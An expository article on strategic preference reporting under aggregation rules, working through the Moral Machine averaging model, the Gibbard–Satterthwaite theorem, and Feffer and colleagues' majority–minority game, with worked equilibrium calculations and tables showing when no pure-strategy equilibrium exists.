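# Strategic reporting of preferences: when aggregation rules have no pure-strategy equilibrium, and what that means for AI systems

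## Preferences, aggregation rules and games

People report preferences strategically when they misstate what they want in order to get a better result from a group decision procedure. Such a procedure, called an aggregation rule, turns many people's reported preferences into one decision, or into one set of weights for making many decisions. Elections use aggregation rules, as do committees that average their members' scores and developers who train a machine on the judgments of thousands of people. A report is truthful if it matches the person's real preferences. When people know the rule, one person's best report may depend on what the others report. The rule then becomes a game in the sense of game theory, the mathematical study of choices that depend on each other. Some of these games have no pure-strategy equilibrium, which is a set of definite reports that nobody wants to change.

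### From a survey to an average

One much-studied rule grew out of an online survey. The Moral Machine was a website that showed visitors a self-driving car with failed brakes and asked which of two outcomes they preferred. In one dilemma, staying on course kills two elderly men and an elderly woman who are crossing against the signal, while swerving kills the car's passengers, a man, a woman and a boy. A session had 13 such choices. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reported 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. The strongest preferences were for sparing humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. The preference for the young conflicts with a rule that a German ethics commission proposed in 2017, which forbids distinctions based on personal features such as age. Awad and colleagues did not argue that policymakers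 had to follow public opinion on this point.

Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, turned the answers into a procedure for the car. They had 18,254,285 comparisons from 1,303,778 people and described each outcome by 23 numbers, such as how many children or dogs it would kill. For each respondent they fitted a preference vector, which is a list of weights on those features. An outcome's score is the sum of its features multiplied by their weights, and the person usually prefers the outcome with the higher score. Because people are not perfectly consistent, the model gives a probability for each choice. If β is the vector and x and z are the feature lists of two outcomes, the person picks x with probability Φ(β · (x − z)), where Φ is the cumulative normal curve. They chose the β that made the person's actual answers most likely,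 then took the plain average of all 1.3 million vectors. A car facing a dilemma would score each available outcome with the average vector and choose the highest.

Voting comes only after that. Noothigattu and colleagues proved that plurality, the Borda count and several other common voting rules, applied to the averaged model, all accept its highest-scoring outcome. The choice among those rules therefore hardly matters, and any compromise between people who disagree happens in the averaging. The average summarized the fitted vectors well. On two-way choices, it picked the same winner as a Borda count over the individual models 98.2 percent of the time.

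The paper's list of limitations covers poorly informed or hasty respondents, the small number of answers per person (about 14), and contentious features such as gender and profession. Noothigattu and colleagues expected much of the noise from hasty answers to cancel out, as random mistakes tend to do in an average. Deliberate exaggeration does not cancel out, because people who want the same thing exaggerate in the same direction. Visitors to the Moral Machine had little reason to exaggerate, since the site was meant to study how people judge and their answers would not control a real car. The incentive is more plausible in the paper's second application, in which a few dozen donors, recipients, volunteers and staff of 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh nonprofit, compared organizations that might receive donated food. Noothigattu and colleagues call these participants well informed and thoughtful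 and report no sign of misreporting, but people who understand a system and have a stake in its decisions are best placed to game it.

The survey and the averaging proposal are now part of the field's history, but researchers still use the dilemmas. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues, 2026) uses Moral Machine data to study which options a society should rule out, partly to protect minorities. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the same kind of dilemma to compute a preference vector for each language model and measure its distance from the human average. The averaging rule has become a test case for strategic reporting because *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (Feffer, Heidari and Lipton, 2023) analyzes it as a game between a majority and a minority.

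### How exaggeration pays

In an invented example with two features, a car can swerve and spare four pedestrians, or stay on course and spare three passengers. Each of two groups divides three points of weight between pedestrians spared and passengers spared. The minority, 40 percent of the population, has the true vector (1, 2). It scores swerving at 1 × 4 = 4 and staying at 2 × 3 = 6, so it wants the car to stay. The majority's true vector is (2, 1), so it scores swerving at 8 and staying at 3, and wants the car to swerve. The machine acts on the aggregate vector, which is the weighted average of the two reports.

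| Minority reports | Majority reports | Aggregate vector | Score of swerving | Score of staying | Machine's choice | Pedestrians one passenger is worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2), truthful | (2, 1), truthful | (1.6, 1.4) | 6.4 | 4.2 | Swerve | 0.88 |
| (0, 3) | (2, 1), truthful | (1.2, 1.8) | 4.8 | 5.4 | Stay | 1.50 |
| (0, 3) | (3, 0) | (1.8, 1.2) | 7.2 | 3.6 | Swerve | 0.67 |

With truthful reports, the majority wins this dispute. If the minority pretends not to care about pedestrians at all, the car stays on course and the minority wins. The minority really values one passenger as much as two pedestrians. Its exaggerated report raises the value the machine gives a passenger from 0.88 pedestrians to 1.5, which is closer to 2 without passing it. In any dilemma that these two features describe, the machine's choice therefore matches the minority's real preference at least as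 often as before.

Only the direction of the aggregate vector affects decisions, since doubling both weights doubles both scores and changes no ranking. But without the three-point limit on individual reports, a group could win simply by writing larger numbers than the other. Feffer and colleagues impose a comparable limit by fixing the geometric length of every reported vector at one.

The last row shows what happens when the majority exaggerates too. The car swerves again, and the machine's exchange rate of 0.67 is closer to the majority's real view (half a pedestrian per passenger) than it was when everyone told the truth. The minority is now worse off than under honesty. For instance, in a choice between three pedestrians and four passengers, the machine spares the passengers, as the minority wishes, if it averages the truthful reports, but spares the pedestrians if it averages the exaggerated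 ones.

### Players, best responses and equilibria

In game theory, a player is anyone whose choice affects the result, and a strategy is something a player can choose to do. Here the players are the two groups, and their strategies are the reports they can make. A payoff is a number that measures how good a result is for a player. In the example, a group's payoff goes up as the machine agrees with the group's real preferences more often. A best response is a report that gives a player the highest payoff available, given what the others report. In symbols, the report s is a best response to the others' reports t if u(s, t) ≥ u(s′, t) for every other report s′ the player could make, where u is the player's payoff.

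A pure-strategy equilibrium is a set of definite reports, each of which is a best response to the others. The last row of the table is one. Given the majority's (3, 0), the minority can do no better than (0, 3), because returning to its truthful report would lower the value of a passenger from 0.67 of a pedestrian to 0.36. The majority wants to lower the rate to 0.5 but has no more points to move. The truthful row is not an equilibrium, since either group could gain by changing its own report. The minority prefers the truthful row to the last one but cannot bring it about by changing only its own report.

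Matching pennies is the smallest game with no pure-strategy equilibrium. Two players, Even and Odd, each secretly turn a penny to heads or tails, then reveal it. Even wins a penny from Odd if the coins match, and Odd wins one from Even if they differ.

| | Odd shows heads | Odd shows tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Even shows heads** | Even +1, Odd −1 | Even −1, Odd +1 |
| **Even shows tails** | Even −1, Odd +1 | Even +1, Odd −1 |

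If both coins start on heads, Odd is losing and would switch to tails. Even would then be losing and would also switch to tails. Odd would then go back to heads and Even would follow, so after four switches both coins would show heads again. In every cell of the table, one player would do better by turning their coin over, so the game has no pure-strategy equilibrium.

The game does have an equilibrium if the players choose at random. Let q be the probability that Odd shows heads. Even then expects to win q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1 from showing heads and 1 − 2q from showing tails. If these payoffs differ, Even has a single best reply, Odd has a reply to that, and the cycle starts over. They are equal only when q = 1/2, and the same calculation for Odd's payoffs shows that Even must also show heads with probability 1/2. So in equilibrium each player shows heads half the time and wins nothing on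 average. Either player can exploit any bias in the other's choices. For example, if Even shows heads 60 percent of the time, Odd can always show tails and win an average of 0.2 of a penny per round.

This is a mixed-strategy equilibrium, in which at least one player chooses among strategies at random with fixed probabilities and no player can raise their expected payoff by switching to another strategy. John Nash proved in 1950 that every game with finitely many players and strategies has at least one equilibrium if players can randomize in this way. A group that reports a preference vector can choose from infinitely many reports, so Nash's result does not by itself guarantee an equilibrium.

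### The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

A rule is strategyproof if no one can gain by reporting untruthfully, whatever the others report. Neither the averaging rule in the example nor the Borda count is strategyproof. In the Borda count, voters rank the options, and each option earns more points the higher a voter places it. *CSC304 L15*, a set of university lecture slides by Shah, quotes Borda's eighteenth-century answer to critics, "My scheme is intended only for honest men!" The slides also give two strategyproof rules that are of little use, which are to let one fixed voter decide everything or to always choose the same option regardless of the votes.

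Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved in the 1970s that a wide class of rules for ranked ballots must be either dictatorial or manipulable. *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance* (Gibbard, 1977) states the result for any rule that collects rankings, uses no chance, and selects a single outcome, provided that three or more outcomes are possible and voters may hold any ranking of the options. A rule is dictatorial if one voter always gets their first choice among the possible outcomes. It is manipulable if, for some combination of preferences, a voter can get a result they prefer by submitting a false ranking.

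Each condition is needed. With only two possible outcomes, majority vote is strategyproof, because voting against one's favorite can only hurt it. Rules that use chance can also be strategyproof. One example is to draw a ballot at random and follow it, although Gibbard calls such schemes unattractive. Restricting preferences can also remove the incentive to lie. For example, if the options lie on a line and everyone prefers options nearer to their own favorite, nobody gains by lying when the rule chooses the median of the reported favorites.

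Preference vectors are not rankings, so the theorem does not directly cover averaging. Gibbard (1973), in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, proved a broader result that holds for any form of ballot. Apart from trivial procedures, no procedure without chance can guarantee that every player, whatever their preferences, has a strategy that is best regardless of what the others do. But this result also assumes that players could have any preferences. A group that wants the aggregate vector as close as possible to its own has a narrower range of possible preferences, so the case against averaging requires a separate proof. Feffer and colleagues give one for their two-group model. They show that whatever the minority reports, the majority can choose a report that makes the aggregate vector equal the majority's true vector, and that this report is usually untruthful.

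The theorem proves only that someone can sometimes gain from a false report when the others are truthful. It does not cover how often this happens, or what happens when several people try it at once. *Cognitive Hierarchy and Voting Manipulation* (Elkind, Grandi and colleagues, 2018) gives an example with four voters and three options, A, B and C. Each voter names two options, the most-named option wins, and ties go to the earlier letter. Two voters rank the options B, C, A, one ranks them A, C, B, and one ranks them C, B, A. If all name their top two, C gets four votes and wins. Either of the first two voters can make B win by naming A instead of C. If both do it, A wins, which is the worst result for both of them.

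So the rule is manipulable, and manipulating can backfire. Yet the game between these two voters has two pure-strategy equilibria: in each, one of them misreports, the other stays truthful, and B wins. The group is not clearly worse off, since two of the four voters prefer B to C and the other two prefer C to B. In *Games Gibbard–Satterthwaite Manipulators Play*, Elkind, Grandi and colleagues studied games in which each player could gain by being the only one to misreport. They found that every such game with two players and two possible votes each has a pure-strategy equilibrium, as does every such game under plurality voting, where each voter names one option. When ballots name four options, some of these games have none.

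### Three separate questions

Someone judging an aggregation rule therefore has to ask whether it is strategyproof, whether the reporting game has a pure-strategy equilibrium, and whether the outcome at equilibrium is acceptable. If a rule is strategyproof, truthful reports are always a pure-strategy equilibrium, because nobody can gain by misreporting. A game can also have a pure-strategy equilibrium when the rule is not strategyproof, as the driving and four-voter examples show.

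Whether an outcome is acceptable is a separate question from whether the rule is strategyproof or has a pure-strategy equilibrium. A dictatorship is strategyproof and stable, but only the dictator's preferences count. In the averaging game that Feffer and colleagues analyze, the minority loses every disputed case whenever a pure-strategy equilibrium exists. Matching pennies has no pure-strategy equilibrium, yet each player can expect to win half the rounds. Judging an outcome also requires a standard from outside the game. Someone who thinks a 40 percent minority should prevail in about 40 percent of disputes will want a different rule from someone who thinks the majority should always prevail, and computing the equilibrium will not settle which of them is right.

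## Turning an aggregation rule into a game

An aggregation rule maps reports to results. *Acyclic Games and Iterative Voting* (2016) calls such a mapping a game form, which becomes a game once the analyst adds the players' preferences. Under the same rule, truthful reports may be an equilibrium for one set of preferences but not for another. The analyst also has to decide who the players are, which reports they may make, what they know, and whether they report at the same time, since each of these choices can affect whether truthful reports are an equilibrium.

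### Individuals or groups as players

The obvious players are the people who report their preferences. In a large population, though, analyzing the game this way can rule out almost no outcomes. Meir, Lev and Rosenschein (2014), in *A Local-Dominance Theory of Voting Equilibria*, point out that in plurality voting with at least three voters, almost any set of votes is a pure-strategy equilibrium. Even if everyone votes for the same candidate, and it is the one they all like least, no voter has a reason to switch because no single vote can change the result.

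Treating like-minded people as one player removes such equilibria, because a bloc can do things that its members cannot do one at a time. But it assumes that the members can coordinate, and *Aggregating Information and Preferences with Bounded-Size Deviations* (Han, Schoenebeck and colleagues, 2025) shows how much can depend on that assumption. In the paper's model, a majority and a minority with opposite interests choose between two policies by majority vote. Which policy suits which group depends on a fact that nobody observes directly, and each voter has only a noisy private clue about it. If every coalition that can act together is smaller than a threshold, which depends on the size of the majority, there is an approximate equilibrium in which a large electorate almost certainly picks the policy that a fully informed majority would want. If coalitions can reach the threshold, there is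 no such equilibrium.

*Aggregation of Antagonistic Contingent Preferences* (2024) explains why the majority's size matters in this kind of vote. A large majority can assign some members to cancel the minority's votes and still have enough left to decide the result. A minority that votes as a bloc can beat a slim majority under at least one version of the hidden fact.

Feffer and colleagues use two players, each an entire group. The minority is a share α of the population, where α is less than half, and the majority is the remaining 1 − α. All members of a group have the same true preference vector. Feffer and colleagues acknowledge that real groups are not uniform, but they make this assumption to isolate what averaging does to a minority. They argue that the problems do not simply disappear when members differ.

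### Which reports are allowed

In the two-group model, each group reports a vector of length one, which may point in any direction. If the majority reports **a** and the minority reports **d**, the aggregate vector is (1 − α)**a** + α**d**.

The limits on reports affect the result. The driving example reached an equilibrium because both groups ran out of points to move, and one passenger ended up worth 0.67 pedestrians. If the same groups instead report vectors of length one, they can use negative weights. The minority can report (−0.45, 0.89), as if it wanted pedestrians to die, and the majority can answer with (0.96, −0.26). These reports are also an equilibrium, but the aggregate vector points exactly along the majority's true vector, and a passenger is worth 0.5 pedestrians. The three-point limit had helped the minority by restricting the majority's response.

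Survey respondents do not usually submit vectors. Noothigattu and colleagues inferred the vectors from people's choices, so someone who wanted to exaggerate would have to answer each question as a person with more extreme weights would. The more consistently a person's answers follow one set of weights, the longer the fitted vector, and longer vectors count for more in a plain average. A strategic respondent could therefore gain influence just by being consistent. Feffer and colleagues avoid both complications by letting groups report their vectors directly and fixing the length.

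### What the players want

Each group wants the machine to make the choice that the group would make, as often as possible. Feffer and colleagues derive a simple formula for this. Someone with preference vector **v** prefers outcome **x** to outcome **y** when **v** · (**x** − **y**) is positive, so all that matters is which side of a line the difference **x** − **y** falls on. The line is perpendicular to **v**. A second preference vector, at an angle φ to the first, has its own line, and the two lines also cross at the angle φ. The vectors disagree about any difference that falls between the lines, in one of two opposite wedges that are each φ wide. Together the wedges cover 2φ out of 360°. If every direction is equally likely, then

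share of choices on which two vectors agree = 1 − φ/180°,

or 1 − φ/π with the angle in radians. Two vectors at right angles agree on half of all choices, and two opposite vectors agree on none. With more than two features, the same reasoning applies in the plane that contains both vectors.

The formula requires the alternatives to be spherically symmetric, meaning their distribution looks the same from every direction. Real dilemmas can easily break this condition. The true vectors in the driving example, (2, 1) and (1, 2), are 37° apart, so the formula predicts disagreement on about 20 percent of choices. But if every dilemma sets pedestrians against passengers, no option is better for both, and half of the possible directions from one option to the other never occur. If the dilemmas are spread evenly over the remaining half, the groups disagree on 41 percent of them.

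Even without symmetry, turning the aggregate vector towards a group's true vector within the plane never reduces the agreement between the two, whichever dilemmas are common. But the exact percentages depend on symmetry, and so does the comparison between turning the aggregate vector clockwise and anticlockwise, which matters a great deal when the groups are nearly opposed. The formula also counts every disagreement equally, whether one life is at stake or ten.

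For their proofs, Feffer and colleagues replace the share of choices with the cosine of the angle between the aggregate vector and the group's true vector. Both measures fall as the angle grows, so they rank certain outcomes in the same order and give the same best responses and pure-strategy equilibria, but they can rank gambles differently. Suppose a group can either have an aggregate vector 60° from its own for certain or toss a coin between 0° and 120°. It expects to agree with two thirds of the machine's choices either way, but the expected cosine is 0.5 for the certain outcome and 0.25 for the coin toss. A mixed-strategy equilibrium depends on such comparisons, so an analyst has to specify which payoff the players have.

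Small changes to the payoffs can determine whether an equilibrium exists. Meir and colleagues review models of plurality voting in which voters get a negligible bonus for voting truthfully. The bonus eliminates many absurd equilibria, but sometimes it leaves no equilibrium at all. In *Equilibria of Plurality Voting with Abstentions*, Desmedt and Elkind (2010) let people abstain and slightly reduce the payoff of anyone who votes. With two candidates, truthful voting is an equilibrium without this reduction, but with it there is no pure-strategy equilibrium whenever most voters, but not all, prefer the same candidate.

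An example with three voters shows why. Two prefer A and one prefers B. If both A supporters vote and the B supporter stays home, one of the A supporters can save the cost of voting by staying home too. The B supporter would then vote to force a tie, which a coin toss would settle. The absent A supporter would come back to break the tie, and the B supporter, now certain to lose, would stay home again.

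### The truthful benchmark

To judge what strategic reporting does to the minority, one has to know how it would do if everyone were truthful. The angle φ between the groups' true vectors is the opposition angle, and 180° means that they disagree about everything. A disputed case is a choice on which the groups truly disagree. Let ψ be the angle between the majority's true vector and the aggregate vector. When both groups are truthful,

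tan ψ = α sin φ / (1 − α + α cos φ).

The aggregate vector then lies between the two true vectors, and the minority wins a share ψ/φ of disputed cases. For example, if α = 0.4 and φ = 120°, then tan ψ = 0.346/0.4, so ψ is about 41° and the minority wins 41/120, or about 34 percent, of disputed cases. The table gives the results for a 40 percent minority at other angles.

| Opposition angle φ | Share of all choices in dispute | Angle ψ from majority's vector to aggregate vector | Disputed cases the minority wins |
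|---|---|---|---|
| 30° | 17% | 12° | 40% |
| 60° | 33% | 23° | 39% |
| 90° | 50% | 34° | 37% |
| 120° | 67% | 41° | 34% |
| 150° | 83% | 38° | 26% |
| 170° | 94% | 19° | 11% |
| 180° | 100% | 0° | 0% |

So a 40 percent minority wins less than 40 percent of disputes, and its share falls as the groups' disagreement grows. This happens because the machine uses only the direction of the weighted average of the two true vectors. Both vectors end on a circle of radius one, and their average lies on the straight line between the end points, 40 percent of the way from the majority's end to the minority's. The middle of that line is nearest to the center of the circle, so a step there changes the direction from the center more than an equally long step near either end. The first 40 percent of the line therefore covers less than 40 percent of the angle between the vectors.

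The effect is small when the vectors are close together, because the line then almost follows the circle. When they are opposite, the line runs through the center, and every point on the majority's side of the center lies in the majority's direction. The minority's report then shortens the aggregate vector without turning it. Smaller minorities fall further short. At 120°, a 20 percent minority wins only about 12 percent of disputes.

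This can happen even when everyone answers honestly. A developer who averages the answers and expects each group to prevail in proportion to its size will be wrong, and the error will be largest where the groups disagree most.

### Information and timing

The two-group game assumes that each group knows the averaging rule, both population shares and both true vectors. Having less information does not always make people more honest. Meir and colleagues give an example with 100 voters, where 45 plan to vote for candidate a, 40 for b and 15 for c. One of c's supporters prefers b to a. If this voter knows the exact totals, there is no point in switching to b, because b would still lose. If the totals come from a rough poll and a and b might be tied, switching could make b win.

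Information can also affect which equilibrium people reach. *Strategic Proxy Voting on the Line* (2023) studies votes in which representatives act for other people and may misstate their own positions. Under mild conditions, a series of these misstatements leads to the best equilibrium for society. Representatives with only partial information may reach an equilibrium worse than having no delegation, but they still reach the best one if they avoid moves they might regret.

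Feffer and colleagues also assume that the groups report simultaneously. If people instead report one at a time and see all earlier reports, a game with finitely many possible reports always has a pure-strategy equilibrium. Desmedt and Elkind study this kind of sequential reporting in elections where voting takes a little effort. In the three-voter example, suppose an A supporter goes first, then the B supporter, then the other A supporter. The first votes for A. The B supporter stays home, knowing that the last voter would cancel any vote for B. The last voter then stays home too, and A wins by one vote to none. Finding such an equilibrium requires reasoning backward from the last voter. Meir and colleagues note that people usually fail to do this.

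Order matters for averaging too. If the majority reports last, it can cancel the effect of any minority report, so the minority wins no disputes. Going last would help the minority, though not by much. When α = 0.4 and φ = 150°, a minority that reports last can turn the aggregate vector by at most 42°. The majority would therefore lean its report almost 30° away from the minority's true vector. If it leaned any further, the minority would do better by pulling the other way around the circle. The aggregate vector would end up about 12° to the minority's side of the majority's true vector, and the minority would win about 8 percent of disputes, compared with 26 percent when both groups are truthful.

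### Do group members need to collude?

The two-player game treats each group of survey respondents as a single player. Feffer and colleagues argue informally that their results hold even if group members do not collude, as long as everyone knows the direction of the aggregate vector and the relative sizes of the groups. If separate reporting led to a different aggregate vector than collusion would, at least one group would be doing worse than it could. Since members of a group all have the same payoff, at least one member would also be doing worse than they could, which a rational person would not accept.

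If a group's reports are jointly its best answer to the other group's reports, no member can gain by changing only their own report, because the group could already have chosen the resulting combination and it is no better. *The Benefits of Coarse Preferences* (2022) states the general point that, in games where all players receive the same payoff, a combination of strategies that is best for everyone must be an equilibrium.

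But the argument also needs the reverse, that whenever a group is doing worse than it could, some member can improve matters alone. Desmedt and Elkind give a counterexample with four voters who all like A best. Two of them vote for their second choice, B, and the other two vote for their second choice, C, so B and C tie. Anyone who switched to A would make the candidate they like least win, so nobody switches, even though all four would prefer A to win.

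Members can also fail by all making the same sensible choice. In the earlier four-voter example, the two like-minded voters got their worst result if both misreported. *Is it ever safe to vote strategically?* (Slinko and White, 2013) calls this overshooting and shows that it can also happen under the Borda count. Averaging can produce it too when the groups' vectors are close together, because members who all exaggerate as much as possible may push the aggregate vector past their own.

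Finding the best joint plan can also be difficult. Chu and Halpern prove in *On the NP-Completeness of Finding an Optimal Strategy in Games* that it can be computationally hard even for two players with the same payoff, if chance moves first and each player sees only part of the result. The averaging game has no such chance move, so the main difficulty there is that individuals can get stuck, rather than that the plan is hard to calculate.

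As an example worked out from the model, suppose that 600 majority members and 400 minority members report separately, with the majority's true vector at 0° and the minority's at 150°. Every minority member reports 90°, and every majority member reports −42°, which cancels the sideways component of the minority's reports. The aggregate vector then points at 0°, exactly where the majority wants it. A minority member who changed only their own report could move the aggregate vector by at most about a quarter of a degree, and only away from 150°. No member can gain by changing only their own report, so these reports are a pure-strategy equilibrium.

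If all 400 minority members changed their reports together, they could rotate the aggregate vector 84° the other way around the circle. It would then be 126° from their true vector instead of 150°, and the machine would pick the option they prefer in 30 percent of all choices instead of 17 percent. But the change would help them only if at least 259 of the 400 switched together.

Feffer and colleagues prove that, for the same shares and the same opposition angle, the game between two unified groups has no pure-strategy equilibrium. That result therefore depends on groups acting together, contrary to their informal argument. It applies to a minority with a party, a campaign or some other way to get most of its members to change their reports at once. A minority that can't coordinate like this can remain in a stable outcome in which it loses every dispute.

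## Testing for a pure-strategy equilibrium when preference vectors are averaged

When each group acts as one player, whether the averaging game has a pure-strategy equilibrium depends only on the minority's share α and the opposition angle φ. Feffer and colleagues prove this by working out how far each group can turn the aggregate vector. Below, the majority's true vector points at 0°, the minority's at φ, and positive angles run anticlockwise.

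### What the majority can always do

Any report has a part that runs along the majority's true vector and a sideways part at right angles to it. If the minority reports the angle D, its sideways pull on the aggregate vector is α sin D. The majority can cancel that pull by reporting the angle A that satisfies

(1 − α) sin A = −α sin D.

Such an angle always exists because α is smaller than 1 − α. Once the sideways parts cancel, only the parts along 0° remain, and the majority's forward part is larger than any backward part from the minority, so the aggregate vector points at exactly 0°. For example, if a 40 percent minority truthfully reports 120°, the majority reports −35.3° and gets its ideal of 0°.

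The same answer in vector form works for any number of features. If **m** is the majority's true vector and **d** is the minority's report, the majority reports

**a** = (L**m** − α**d**) / (1 − α), where L = α(**d** · **m**) + √(α²(**d** · **m**)² + 1 − 2α).

L is the length of the aggregate vector before rescaling. The formula assumes that 1 − 2α is positive, which means that the majority is more than half of the total.

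If the aggregate vector pointed anywhere other than 0°, the majority could do better by changing its report, so the reports would not be an equilibrium. In any pure-strategy equilibrium, the machine therefore follows the majority's true vector, and the minority loses every disputed case. This argument does not require spherical symmetry, because a machine that acts on the majority's true vector agrees with the majority on whichever choices come up, which is the best outcome the majority could get.

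### How far the minority can turn the average

The minority can change the direction of the aggregate vector, but it can't cancel the majority's contribution. That contribution can be drawn as an arrow of length 1 − α starting at the origin. The minority adds an arrow of length α at its tip and can point it in any direction. The aggregate vector therefore runs from the origin to a point of the minority's choice on the circle of radius α around the tip of the majority's arrow.

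The aggregate vector is turned furthest from the majority's report when it just touches the circle. A line that touches a circle is at right angles to the radius at that point, and the radius here is the minority's arrow. So the minority gets the largest turn by reporting a vector perpendicular to the aggregate vector. The three arrows form a right triangle whose longest side is 1 − α and whose side opposite the turning angle is α, which gives the turning limit:

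δ = arcsin(α / (1 − α)).

With α = 0.4, the ratio is 2/3 and δ is 41.8°. To turn the aggregate vector that far, the minority has to report a vector 131.8° from the majority's report. A report at 90° would turn it by only 33.7°. The larger angle works better because the minority's vector then also cancels part of the majority's.

This power is considerable if the majority reports truthfully. Suppose the groups' true vectors are only 30° apart. A 40 percent minority can report 78.6° and bring the aggregate vector to exactly 30°, its own ideal. It then wins every dispute, compared with 40 percent of them when both groups are truthful. The minority can always do this to a truthful majority if the opposition angle is no larger than δ.

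### The equilibrium when it exists

At a pure-strategy equilibrium, the aggregate vector must point at 0°, because otherwise the majority would change its report. It must also lie at the edge of the range that the minority can reach, because otherwise the minority would turn it further toward its own true vector. Both conditions hold only if the majority reports a vector at −δ and the minority reports one at 90°, which turns the aggregate vector back by δ.

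When α = 0.4 and φ = 120°, there is a pure-strategy equilibrium in which the majority reports −41.8° and the minority reports 90°. The sideways parts of the two reports are 0.6 × sin(−41.8°) = −0.4 and 0.4 × sin 90° = 0.4, so they cancel, and the aggregate vector points at 0°. This is the majority's true direction, so the majority can't gain by changing its report. The minority can't gain either, because it can only move the aggregate vector to directions between −83.6° and 0°. Of these, 0° is the nearest to its true vector, at a distance of 120°, while −83.6° is 156.4° away.

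The minority wins none of the disputed cases here, though it would win 34 percent if both groups were truthful. But it would do even worse if it alone returned to the truth. If it reported 120° while the majority stayed at −41.8°, the aggregate vector would move to about −12°, and the machine would agree with the minority on 27 percent of all choices instead of 33 percent. The majority also has a reason to keep its current report. If it reported truthfully while the minority stayed at 90°, the aggregate vector would move to 33.7°, and the majority would lose 28 percent of disputes instead of none.

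Feffer and colleagues show that whenever the opposition angle is below the threshold derived in the next part, these are the only equilibrium reports. The reports don't depend on φ. A 40 percent minority reports 90° whether its true vector is 10° or 130° from the majority's, and the majority's report is the same in both cases. Judging by the reports alone, the two groups are 131.8° apart and seem to disagree on nearly three quarters of all choices, even when their true angle is 10° and they disagree on only 6 percent. So a developer could not use equilibrium reports to find out how divided the population is, although the machine built on them would follow the majority perfectly.

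The groups can reach these reports by taking turns responding to each other. If φ = 120° and the majority starts by reporting truthfully, the successive reports are minority 131.8°, majority −29.8°, minority 102.0°, majority −40.7°, minority 91.1°, majority −41.8°. After that, the changes are too small to matter.

### Where the equilibrium breaks down

Now let the groups be 170° apart, with α still 0.4. If the majority reports −41.8° and the minority reports 90°, the aggregate vector again points at 0°, which is 170° from the minority's true vector. If the minority instead reported −173.6°, the aggregate vector would turn clockwise to −83.6°, which is only 106.4° from the minority's true vector, measured the other way round the circle. The minority's agreement with the machine would rise from 6 to 41 percent of all choices. The majority shifted its report clockwise to offset a counterclockwise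 pull, and that shift helps the minority pull the aggregate vector clockwise.

The general condition comes from comparing the two routes. With the majority at −δ, the minority can leave the aggregate vector at 0°, at a distance of φ, or turn it to −2δ, at a distance of 360° − φ − 2δ. Turning it the other way is better when φ is the larger of the two, which happens when

φ > 180° − δ.

Beyond this angle, the only candidate fails, so no pure-strategy equilibrium exists. The table gives this angle for minorities of different sizes and the share of all choices the groups would disagree on at that angle, assuming spherically symmetric alternatives.

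| Minority's share α | Turning limit δ | Threshold 180° − δ | Share of choices in dispute at the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 6.4° | 173.6° | 96% |
| 0.20 | 14.5° | 165.5° | 92% |
| 0.30 | 25.4° | 154.6° | 86% |
| 0.40 | 41.8° | 138.2° | 77% |
| 0.45 | 54.9° | 125.1° | 69% |

In Feffer and colleagues' summary, there is no equilibrium if the groups are nearly opposed and close in size. The more opposed the groups are, the more they can differ in size and still have no equilibrium. Solving the inequality for α shows that, at an opposition angle φ above 90°, the pure-strategy equilibrium disappears once the minority's share exceeds sin φ / (1 + sin φ). This threshold is 46 percent at 120°, one third at 150°, and about 15 percent at 170°. If the groups are exactly opposed, even a tiny minority removes the equilibrium. At 90° or less, a pure-strategy equilibrium always exists, however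 large the minority.

The equilibrium disappears only at extreme levels of disagreement. Even a 45 percent minority has to disagree with the majority on about 69 percent of all choices. The two groups in the driving example, whose true vectors are 37° apart, are far below that level. Groups that share the strong preferences Awad and colleagues found, such as sparing humans over animals and more lives over fewer, are also unlikely to reach it. For most pairs of groups, the model therefore predicts a stable result in which the majority gets everything it wants. It predicts instability when a population is split over nearly all the choices the machine will face, which could happen if a developer asks only about the features on which people disagree.

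Unlike the majority's advantage at equilibrium, the threshold depends on spherical symmetry, and another mix of choices would generally put it somewhere else.

Adding more features does not change this. Noothigattu and colleagues used 23 features, and two true vectors in 23 dimensions still span a plane. Feffer and colleagues prove that any pure-strategy equilibrium must lie in that plane. If the majority's report pointed out of the plane, the minority's report would be turning the aggregate vector back to the majority's ideal. The minority could instead turn the aggregate vector by the same number of degrees straight toward its own true vector and end up closer to it, since the direct route between two points on a sphere is the shortest.

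### The cycle of replies

Above the threshold, each group's best reply gives the other a reason to change its report. The table lists the successive best replies for α = 0.4 and φ = 170°, starting from truthful reports.

| Who moves | New report | Aggregate vector | Machine agrees with minority | Machine agrees with majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both start truthful | 0° and 170° | 18.6° | 16% | 90% |
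| Minority | 131.8° | 41.8° | 29% | 77% |
| Majority | −29.8° | 0° | 6% | 100% |
| Minority | −161.6° | −71.6° | 34% | 60% |
| Majority | 12.1° | 0° | 6% | 100% |
| Minority | 144.0° | 54.0° | 36% | 70% |
| Majority | −23.1° | 0° | 6% | 100% |

The percentages are shares of all choices, and they can add up to more than 100 because the groups agree on some choices. Each time the majority leans one way to cancel the minority's pull, the minority switches sides. If the sequence continues, the majority's reports settle into alternating between about 19° and −19°, and the minority's between about 151° and −151°. This resembles matching pennies, since the majority tries to guess which side the minority will pull toward and the minority tries to prevent that.

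When the aggregate vector is at −71.6°, the two agreement figures in the table add up to only 94 percent. The groups agree with each other on one choice in eighteen, and in every one of those cases the machine does the opposite of what both want. The minority accepts this because in return it gets its way in more than a third of the disputed cases, which are nearly all of the cases. A developer who saw the machine act against what both groups want might look for a bug in the code, when the cause would be the groups' strategic reports.

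A cycle suggests that a game may have no pure-strategy equilibrium, but doesn't prove it. Suppose each player in matching pennies may also stand the coin on its edge. If both do so, each wins two pennies, and if only one does, each loses two. Both coins on edge is a pure-strategy equilibrium. Players who start from heads and tails would still keep following the original cycle and never reach this equilibrium, because a player who stands a coin on its edge alone loses two pennies. For averaging, we prove there is no pure-strategy equilibrium by ruling out every candidate, as above, and the cycle only illustrates the result.

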